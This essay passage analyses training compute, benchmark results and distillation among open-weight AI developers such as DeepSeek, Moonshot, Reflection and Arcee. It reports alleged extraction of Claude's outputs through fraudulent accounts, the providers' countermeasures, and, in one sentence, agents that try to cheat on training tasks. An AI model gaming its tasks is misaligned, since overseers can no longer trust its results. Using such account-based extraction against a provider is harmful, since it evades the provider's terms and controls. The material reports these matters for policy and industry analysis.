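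It isn't clear how much other developers need to spend on such generated text. For its latest model, DeepSeek filtered out poor machine translations and the output of weaker models, reasoning that they mostly repeat existing information and may do harm over a long training run. This is compatible with DatologyAI's approach, which started from carefully selected documents, but it shows that more generated text isn't always better.

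Finally, the reported cost of a model leaves out the cost of training any stronger model used as its teacher. Arcee used stronger models to write some of its post-training examples, but Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost five times Trinity's total. Microsoft also wanted a stronger model, so the difference does not measure how much compute a teacher saves. Still, Microsoft's total is closer to the compute needed to develop a model's abilities without a teacher.

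### What Arcee got for $20 million

Before post-training, Trinity Large scored 66.0% on MMLU-Pro. The base model of DeepSeek V3.2, a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters, scored 65.5%. On the older MMLU test, DeepSeek's model led 87.8% to 82.6%. Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little, but Arcee seems to have come fairly close to DeepSeek's previous generation with less than half of V3's compute.

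Post-training made a much bigger difference on some tasks. Arcee's first release, Trinity Large Preview, had only a short reinforcement-learning stage and scored 24% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. Trinity-Large-Thinking, a later version with reasoning training, scored 96%. Almost none of this gain would show up in pre-training loss.

The table compares Trinity-Large-Thinking with Claude Opus 4.6, using scores that The Decoder took from Arcee's model card.

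| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PinchBench (tasks for agents) | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.3 | 89.2 |

Trinity almost matched Claude at agent tasks but got more than twice as many science questions wrong. Arcee published these scores itself, so they may favour the tests it trained for. Even if the scores are accurate, Arcee spent $20 million on a model that could replace Claude in some automated workflows but doesn't match its general ability.

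### Four weeks of reinforcement learning

Reflection spent far more on a single stage of training. Its model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. That comes to 7.1 million chip-hours, about two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used for V3's entire final run, and on much faster chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this stage would cost $14 million, but chips this new probably cost more per hour.

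The stage was so expensive because it involved more than 100 million attempts across nearly a million training environments. An environment might contain a faulty program and tests that a repair must pass. Reflection used roughly 1.3 billion sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to run and grade the work. On average, each attempt took up to four minutes of one chip's time, including the time spent updating the model. Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended, so more compute would probably have improved them further.

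Yet Beam did not beat the leading open models on coding. Help Net Security gives scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and DeepSWE 1.1, which tests software engineering. The competitors' scores come from Artificial Analysis and Datacurve.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | — |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

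Reflection instead emphasises how little compute Beam uses per answer. It says Beam does about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the compute. The estimate multiplies active parameters by the average number of tokens written, leaving out the compute used to read the prompt and the overhead of running a service. Customers may therefore save less than the estimate suggests.

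Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, according to FutureSearch, and anyone may use them commercially. It had promised to publish a technical report with them. The launch figures cover reinforcement learning but not pre-training, so they don't show the total compute used to train Beam.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released a month before Beam, did much better on DeepSWE with fewer active parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek says it introduced no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to more and better tasks and environments. To make a coding task, one AI agent picks a starting point in a real software project and decides what a solution must achieve. A second agent sets up the project in an isolated container and removes clues to the answer. Several others attempt the task, an inspector agent looks for mistakes and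 ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds.

Any developer can copy this procedure from the report, but not its inputs. DeepSeek started partly from difficult sessions recorded by its staff and outside partners, and it needed millions of sandboxes running at the same time. An improvement of this kind requires users, computers and a model already good enough to write and check the tasks, whereas a small team can adopt a better optimiser by changing some code.

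### Larger runs at the top

The strongest open-weight developers have also expanded pre-training. The table applies the six-operations rule to models with published token counts. The totals are approximate because they leave out post-training and the extra computation for long texts.

| Model | Release | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
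| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | 13 billion / 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion / 552 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

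DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about three times as much compute as V3 had sixteen months earlier. Its total before post-training is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At V3's price per operation, pre-training would have cost about $16 million, but DeepSeek may have paid more or less because it used different methods and perhaps different chips.

One of these methods reduces the work of handling long texts. V4 merges the stored data for groups of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant groups. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory. This mainly makes the model cheaper to use, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model writes millions of attempts.

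V4 also uses the Muon optimiser, as Arcee did for Trinity. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a modified version that kept Moonshot's training run stable. Followers now share many of their basic methods, so any advantage one has over another must come mostly from scale, data or better engineering.

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Its benchmark scores implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight months in overall ability. CAISI considered V4 Pro as capable as GPT-5, which by Epoch AI's speculative estimate took about seven times as much compute as V4 Pro's pre-training.

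Moonshot AI made an even larger model, K3. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that it uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as V4 Pro. Moonshot did not disclose the training data when it launched K3 in July 2026. Pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used for K2, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 33 trillion used for V4 Pro.

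Moonshot says that training K3 was also about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, K2. It credits fewer active experts, better training recipes and two changes described in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. One is a form of attention that needs less memory and computation for long inputs, and the other is a set of connections that let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. If K3 trained on as much text as K2, its effective compute was about eight times K2's, and with 29 trillion tokens it would be fifteen times as high. The increase came from a much larger training run as well as greater efficiency. Fifteenfold is the yearly growth used for a leader in the earlier formulas, so Moonshot may well have kept pace over that year.

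K3 briefly beat the leading models at building web applications. On WebDev Arena, where people compare applications without knowing which model made each one, K3 scored 1,678 to Claude Fable 5's 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. A 44-point lead means that K3 should win about 56% of direct comparisons with Fable 5. The cloud provider Hyperstack notes that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

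Training budgets also leave out the cost of serving customers. After the launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it didn't have enough compute to serve them, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A developer that spends all its money on training can end up unable to meet demand for its model. Publishing the weights lets other companies meet that demand, though the developer may lose the revenue.

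### Which abilities came cheaply

The compute needed for some abilities can fall quickly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which came about five months after V4 Pro, took less than half as much compute to pre-train. DeepSeek tested both models under the same conditions, before post-training.

| Test | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 76.8 | 79.4 |
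| MATH (competition problems) | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 55.2 | 42.3 |

On the first two tests, V4.1 Flash did slightly better despite using less compute. If it were as good in general, the required compute would have fallen 2.3-fold in five months, or about sevenfold a year. This is within the five- to twentyfold range for benchmark scores, and differences in skill between developers can't explain it because both models come from one company. But V4.1 Flash was much worse at recalling facts and somewhat worse with long documents. A developer that needed those abilities could not have halved its compute this way.

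Facts are probably harder to fit into a small model because the model has to store them. V4 Pro has almost three times as many parameters as V4.1 Flash, not counting a separate lookup memory that DeepSeek added to the newer model. V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, also trails V4 Pro in knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size. On reasoning tasks, V4 Flash gets results comparable to V4 Pro's if it can write longer working. A follower can therefore train a small model and make up some of the difference in reasoning by letting it write more working each time someone uses it, but this won't supply facts the model never learned.

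Other followers show a similar pattern. Trinity was close to Claude on agent tasks but not on graduate-level science. DeepSeek claims that V4.1 Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, but acknowledges a gap on science-related agent tasks that need expert knowledge, such as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. That version came out on 26 August 2026, only weeks before the model, so the gap could be due either to the greater knowledge the test requires or to the shorter time developers had to prepare for it.

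### Is the entry price rising?

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, at least for coding and reasoning. Arcee roughly matched DeepSeek's previous generation on some tests with 40% of V3's compute, and DeepSeek soon matched much of V4 Pro's performance with less than half its compute.

Coming close to the current frontier is getting more expensive. DeepSeek's pre-training compute grew a little over twofold a year from V3 to V4 Pro, and K3 may have used twice as much as V4 Pro. Cheaper chips offset part of this growth, but developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, including building and running environments. V3 set an open-weight record in December 2024 after a final run of 2.8 million chip-hours. Reflection's Beam, released in October 2026, used 7.1 million chip-hours on faster chips for reinforcement learning alone and ranked tenth among open-weight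 models.

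## Learning from the leaders: copied methods and distillation

A follower can copy a leader's methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Either approach narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that training on a leader's outputs does this, but copying methods largely doesn't. He doubts, however, that training on outputs makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

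### Copied methods

Methods spread between labs when researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Rivals can also work out a method from a few public hints. Even learning that a goal is reachable helps a lab, because it can then commit people and chips to it. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke four minutes soon after Roger Bannister did.

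His best-documented case comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the training method, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. On a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, which left RoseTTAFold close but about twice as far from a perfect score. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, RoseTTAFold took half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

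The method behind reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. But Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, another leader had it well before DeepSeek's release, and the copying did little to narrow the gap between leaders and followers.

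Copying also takes time. Suppose a follower understood a new method on the day a leader released it and needed three months to train a model. If the leader's effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, it would roughly double in that time. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter, as MiniMax and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments suggests.

One economics study that Ho cites measured how much companies benefit from one another's research. It found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Ho acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for compute efficiency, but an effect of that size gives no reason to expect a tenfold gain.

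Leaders also copy followers. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in detail, and researchers at OpenAI and Google can read those reports. People move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, and many others have left universities, which have very little compute, for the largest companies.

Informal contacts may even favour the leaders. Lambert describes a Silicon Valley culture in which researchers discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. Researchers in Beijing or Paris have fewer such contacts. Chinese labs compensate by building openly on one another's published work, and Lambert thinks this makes China the most likely place for a discovery that lets open models win. However, the leaders could also use that discovery once it was published.

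### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a smaller "student" language model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both the right answer and the most likely wrong one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* contrasts this with today's looser usage, which covers any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

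Followers who learn from closed models have to use the looser kind of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers but doesn't expose the full probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A follower therefore collects questions, has the closed model answer them, discards bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word. Its model can learn from good examples how to break a problem into steps or recover from a mistake.

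Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Leaders do distil their own large models into smaller ones, but they have to train the large ones first, while a follower pays only for the large model's answers.

Distillation also helps labs that have money but can't buy enough chips. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, they can pay for API access and in effect use someone else's hardware. The answers can also be reused. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. With translation, they turned these into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

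### How much compute it saves

The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek's own experiment, which used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's abilities to several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table, from figures that Epoch AI collected, shows how the results depend on the size of the student model. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

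| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of R1 on every test, although it has only 32 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. The training examples came to roughly 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost around $1,100 on H100s rented at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of R1 and of pre-training Qwen. Alibaba had trained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 4,500 times as many tokens.

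How much compute this saved depends on the test. Ho estimates that the students needed several times less pre-training compute for a given GPQA score and orders of magnitude less for a given MATH score. Because these estimates differ so much, he was suspicious of any figure based on a single benchmark and looked for models that had kept most of their abilities across many subjects.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as many tokens as comparable models. Distillation was only part of the recipe that made this possible, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. A saving in tokens is also not the same as a saving in compute, because the token count excludes the millions of GPU-hours that, according to Interconnects, Ai2 used to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3.

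OpenAI's "mini" models are his other example. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but we can't infer from that how much compute OpenAI saved in training it.

Ho concludes that distillation can probably bring a lab very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy, and the examples measure different things. A severalfold saving would still matter a great deal, as the earlier lag formula shows. The table assumes the leader has ten times the follower's training compute and both increase their compute at the same rate.

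| Gain from distillation | Leader's remaining advantage | Lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Lag if it grows 50-fold a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 5× | 7 months | 5 months |
| 4× | 2.5× | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6× | 1.7× | 2 months | 2 months |

In independent tests, the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind. At fifteenfold yearly growth, distillation would need to provide only about a 1.6- to 2.6-fold gain to explain this lag. Either distillation helps less in practice than Ho's examples suggest, or it is making up for other disadvantages, such as learning of new methods late. At fiftyfold growth, the lag can be explained without distillation. But that rate assumes tenfold yearly algorithmic progress, a figure based partly on models that were cheap to train because they learned from stronger ones, so it may already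 include some of the benefit of distillation.

### Where imitation stops working

Very small students lose much of their teacher's ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among the four answers gets 25% right, R1 scored 46 points above guessing and the small student only 9. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

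Factual knowledge is another weak point. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge, as DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash did compared with V4 Pro. A few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a method of reasoning that applies to thousands of problems, but a model can learn an obscure fact only if it appears in the training text.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with distillation because the model learns from its own attempts. A teacher's solution may contain steps the student would never have taken and none of the errors the student usually makes, so the student still has to practise. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. Reflection's training of Beam is an example of how much compute this can take.

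In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert sees distillation mainly as a starting point. It helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics problems, on which American models are far ahead. About a million questions with good answers are enough to get the student model started, but bringing it near the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 takes much more work, including more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation has come to matter less as these later stages have grown.

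The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says that developers of fully open models have struggled to use the newest models as teachers and often get better results from a smaller, unexpected one. Training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse. In newer recipes, the student generates its own answers and is trained on token-by-token corrections from several teachers. This requires the teachers' token probabilities, so a developer can do it with its own models or open-weight ones, but not with Claude through an API.

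### What Anthropic says happened

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Interconnects does.

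| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer wanted | Estimated tokens |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 130–325 billion |

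Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought it was worth training on the newest model's outputs, despite the difficulties Lambert describes.

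The statement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who sent the requests. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress isn't evidence against those controls, since much of that progress came from American models. But others have reached similar conclusions. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting abilities from American models.

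Less direct evidence comes from the models' writing. Researchers compare which words and phrases each model overuses, and some have inferred that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, because he has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

Interconnects considers 150 to 400 billion tokens of Claude data enough to "meaningfully improve" post-training at Moonshot and MiniMax. Ai2 used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of Olmo 3 and could reasonably have used ten times as many. The article dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible. That seems a little hasty, because about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning to Qwen. Still, DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own, and some of its requests concerned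 grading and censorship. Overall, the article concludes that distillation from American models was not crucial to what these labs achieved in post-training.

### The accusations grow

Anthropic made larger claims later in the year. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, it had attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*.

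If those exchanges were as long as the earlier ones may have been, they would total 2 to 5 trillion tokens, at least a hundred times the size of Ai2's dataset. Most of that is very unlikely to have been used directly for fine-tuning. Labs also use strong models to clean and sort other data, which uses many tokens but produces few to train on. The exchanges may also have been shorter, so their number is weak evidence of how much any student model learned.

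The US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint warning in September that named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies also objected to the $5.6 million cost figure for DeepSeek-V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

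Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, and the published design does contain such changes. Lambert adds that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been K3's teacher. Neither point rules out distillation from older models.

The Chinese embassy called a White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete promises.

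An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The evidence on compute fits the second account better, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have expanded their pre-training runs severalfold, which a lab that merely copied answers would have had no reason to pay for.

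### When the teachers stop answering

American companies have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic trained software to recognise suspicious patterns of use, tightened identity checks and began sharing information with other labs. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June, according to Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. In October, Anthropic added measures to protect Claude's internal reasoning (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), which is worth protecting because a student model learns much more from reasoning than from answers alone.

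The September warning goes further and recommends that companies vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning or quietly pass suspected operators to a weaker model. These measures make the data less valuable, but wrongly suspected customers get a worse product and may never learn why.

The effect of these efforts is the closest thing to a test of how much distillation matters. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. As data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, whose latest versions had become useful for distillation.

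If these accounts are right, losing access to distillation caused delays, but developers did not depend on any single teacher model. A follower needs access to only one strong model, so Anthropic's defences do limited good unless its rivals match them. However, the accounts come from a few anonymous people, and new American limits on computing abroad took effect in the same month, which will make it hard to tell what caused any later delays.

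The damage also varies by type of release and by developer. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing access to teacher models mainly affects post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. According to the newsletter Interconnected, labs that have come to rely on distillation will probably face a temporary setback. Independent labs would probably suffer most, it says, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their own products.

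Followers can also learn from one another. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A developer can run an open-weight teacher model on its own machines, so no other company can cut off access. But if the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, a developer using open-weight teachers is learning from models at least that far behind.

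Government action against distillation itself has mostly consisted of warnings and proposals. The White House issued a memorandum in April. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, criticises it for ignoring the connection between distillation and access to chips. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give officials 180 days to identify the companies responsible, according to Just Security. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Congress to pass the bill.

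Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the accused labs' conduct is better described as API abuse. It also warns that a broad crackdown could hurt American developers, who would obey it, more than Chinese developers, who probably wouldn't.

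### Passing the teacher

A model distilled from a stronger one can sometimes surpass it. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, and much of that lead was due to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had unrestricted access to both models and could add its latest methods to the smaller one. An outside developer has access only to what a leader chooses to sell, and the leader may already have something better in-house.

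Distillation also helps less as a follower's model approaches the quality of the teacher model. It adds little once the two are about equally good, and a follower that took the lead would have no stronger model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could end up waiting for others to make the breakthroughs.

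A follower that wants to overtake the leaders therefore needs better methods of its own or more compute. Ho doubts that labs with a tenth of the compute will discover methods faster than the leaders. Lambert thinks open models could win only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs or a way to combine expert models that different groups trained separately.

Distillation reduces the size of the innovation a follower needs to overtake the leader. If distillation gives the follower a fourfold gain, the leader's tenfold advantage falls to 2.5-fold, and a new method worth three times the compute would put the follower ahead. The follower would stay ahead only until the leaders adopted the method too, which they could start doing at once if the follower had published it.

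## Whether the gap in compute and access is widening

By the earlier formula, a follower's lag stays constant only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. Company accounts and chip sales give a rough idea of whether followers' compute is growing that fast. Besides any advantage in training compute, leaders can keep their best models from the public and use them to speed up their own research.

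### What leaders and followers spend

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances. The figures cover different periods, so the last row of the table scales the Chinese companies' figures up to a full year, assuming spending stayed level.

| Spending on compute | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
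|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $180 million | $192 million |
| Total at a full-year rate | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million |

On this basis, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. It spent about seven times their combined total on research and training, and around 40 times their combined total on serving customers. Z.ai put 95% of its compute spending into research and training, compared with 60% at Anthropic. Total budgets therefore overstate the disadvantage of a small lab with few customers, though revenue from customers also funds a leader's next data centre.

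Anthropic's compute bill has since grown almost fourfold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The part that went to training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, to at least $5.9 billion. To keep pace with the total, Z.ai would have had to increase its half-yearly spending from $192 million to about $740 million. Epoch AI's comparison stops in 2025, so it doesn't show whether Z.ai did.

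By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion every three months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the two American companies' combined AI revenue, so they have much less income to fund similar growth.

Dollars are an imperfect guide to computing capacity because companies pay different prices for different chips. Epoch AI therefore also estimates capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million by then and Anthropic had 1.2 million. SpaceXAI, the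 smallest of the five leading American developers Epoch AI counted, had 615,000.

Contracts already signed suggest more growth. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments, almost all for computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That $70 billion is nearly twice its current annual rate of spending. Some of the total may never be spent, because either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

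The companies that build the data centres are also spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest around $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will together invest over $1 trillion in 2027. Not all of this hardware goes to leading developers. SpaceX rents out some of its hardware, and a start-up with enough money can rent from the same cloud companies as Anthropic. But Reflection's bill for rented compute is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's.

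The leaders can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while OpenAI's own capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. A company can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that most AI chips are used elsewhere, so the leaders can still increase their share. Once they no longer can, their growth will have to slow to the pace of chip production. Money may also become tighter. By mid-2026, Epoch AI expected five large technology companies' spending on data centres to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year.

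### Why a wider gap may hardly show

The gap in compute used for individual training runs has grown much less than these budgets suggest. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho found that this gap had grown for both Chinese and open-weight developers, but not dramatically. Their lag in capability had stayed roughly constant. He guessed that the gap in overall compute had not changed much either, but said there was too little data to check.

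Training-compute trends are hard to interpret because the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Ho suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, like Grok 3 and Grok 4, was inefficient for its size. Labs also adopted reasoning training at different times, which complicated the comparison.

Even a large change in the compute ratio has a modest effect on the lag. If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling their compute advantage over a follower adds about three months to the lag. Published estimates of the average lag have margins of error almost that wide. The leaders' compute advantage could therefore have doubled since 2024 without anyone being able to tell from benchmark scores.

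### Chips for Chinese developers

Even with enough money, Chinese developers can't freely buy the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them, because American export controls restrict their sale to China. Chinese companies can still use chips they bought earlier, rent capacity abroad, buy smuggled chips or turn to Chinese suppliers. In November 2026 the United States tightened the rules on renting abroad, and VOA reported that this could delay the next flagship Chinese models.

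Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's total. This comparison understates the American advantage in chip supply, because American developers have other suppliers. Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

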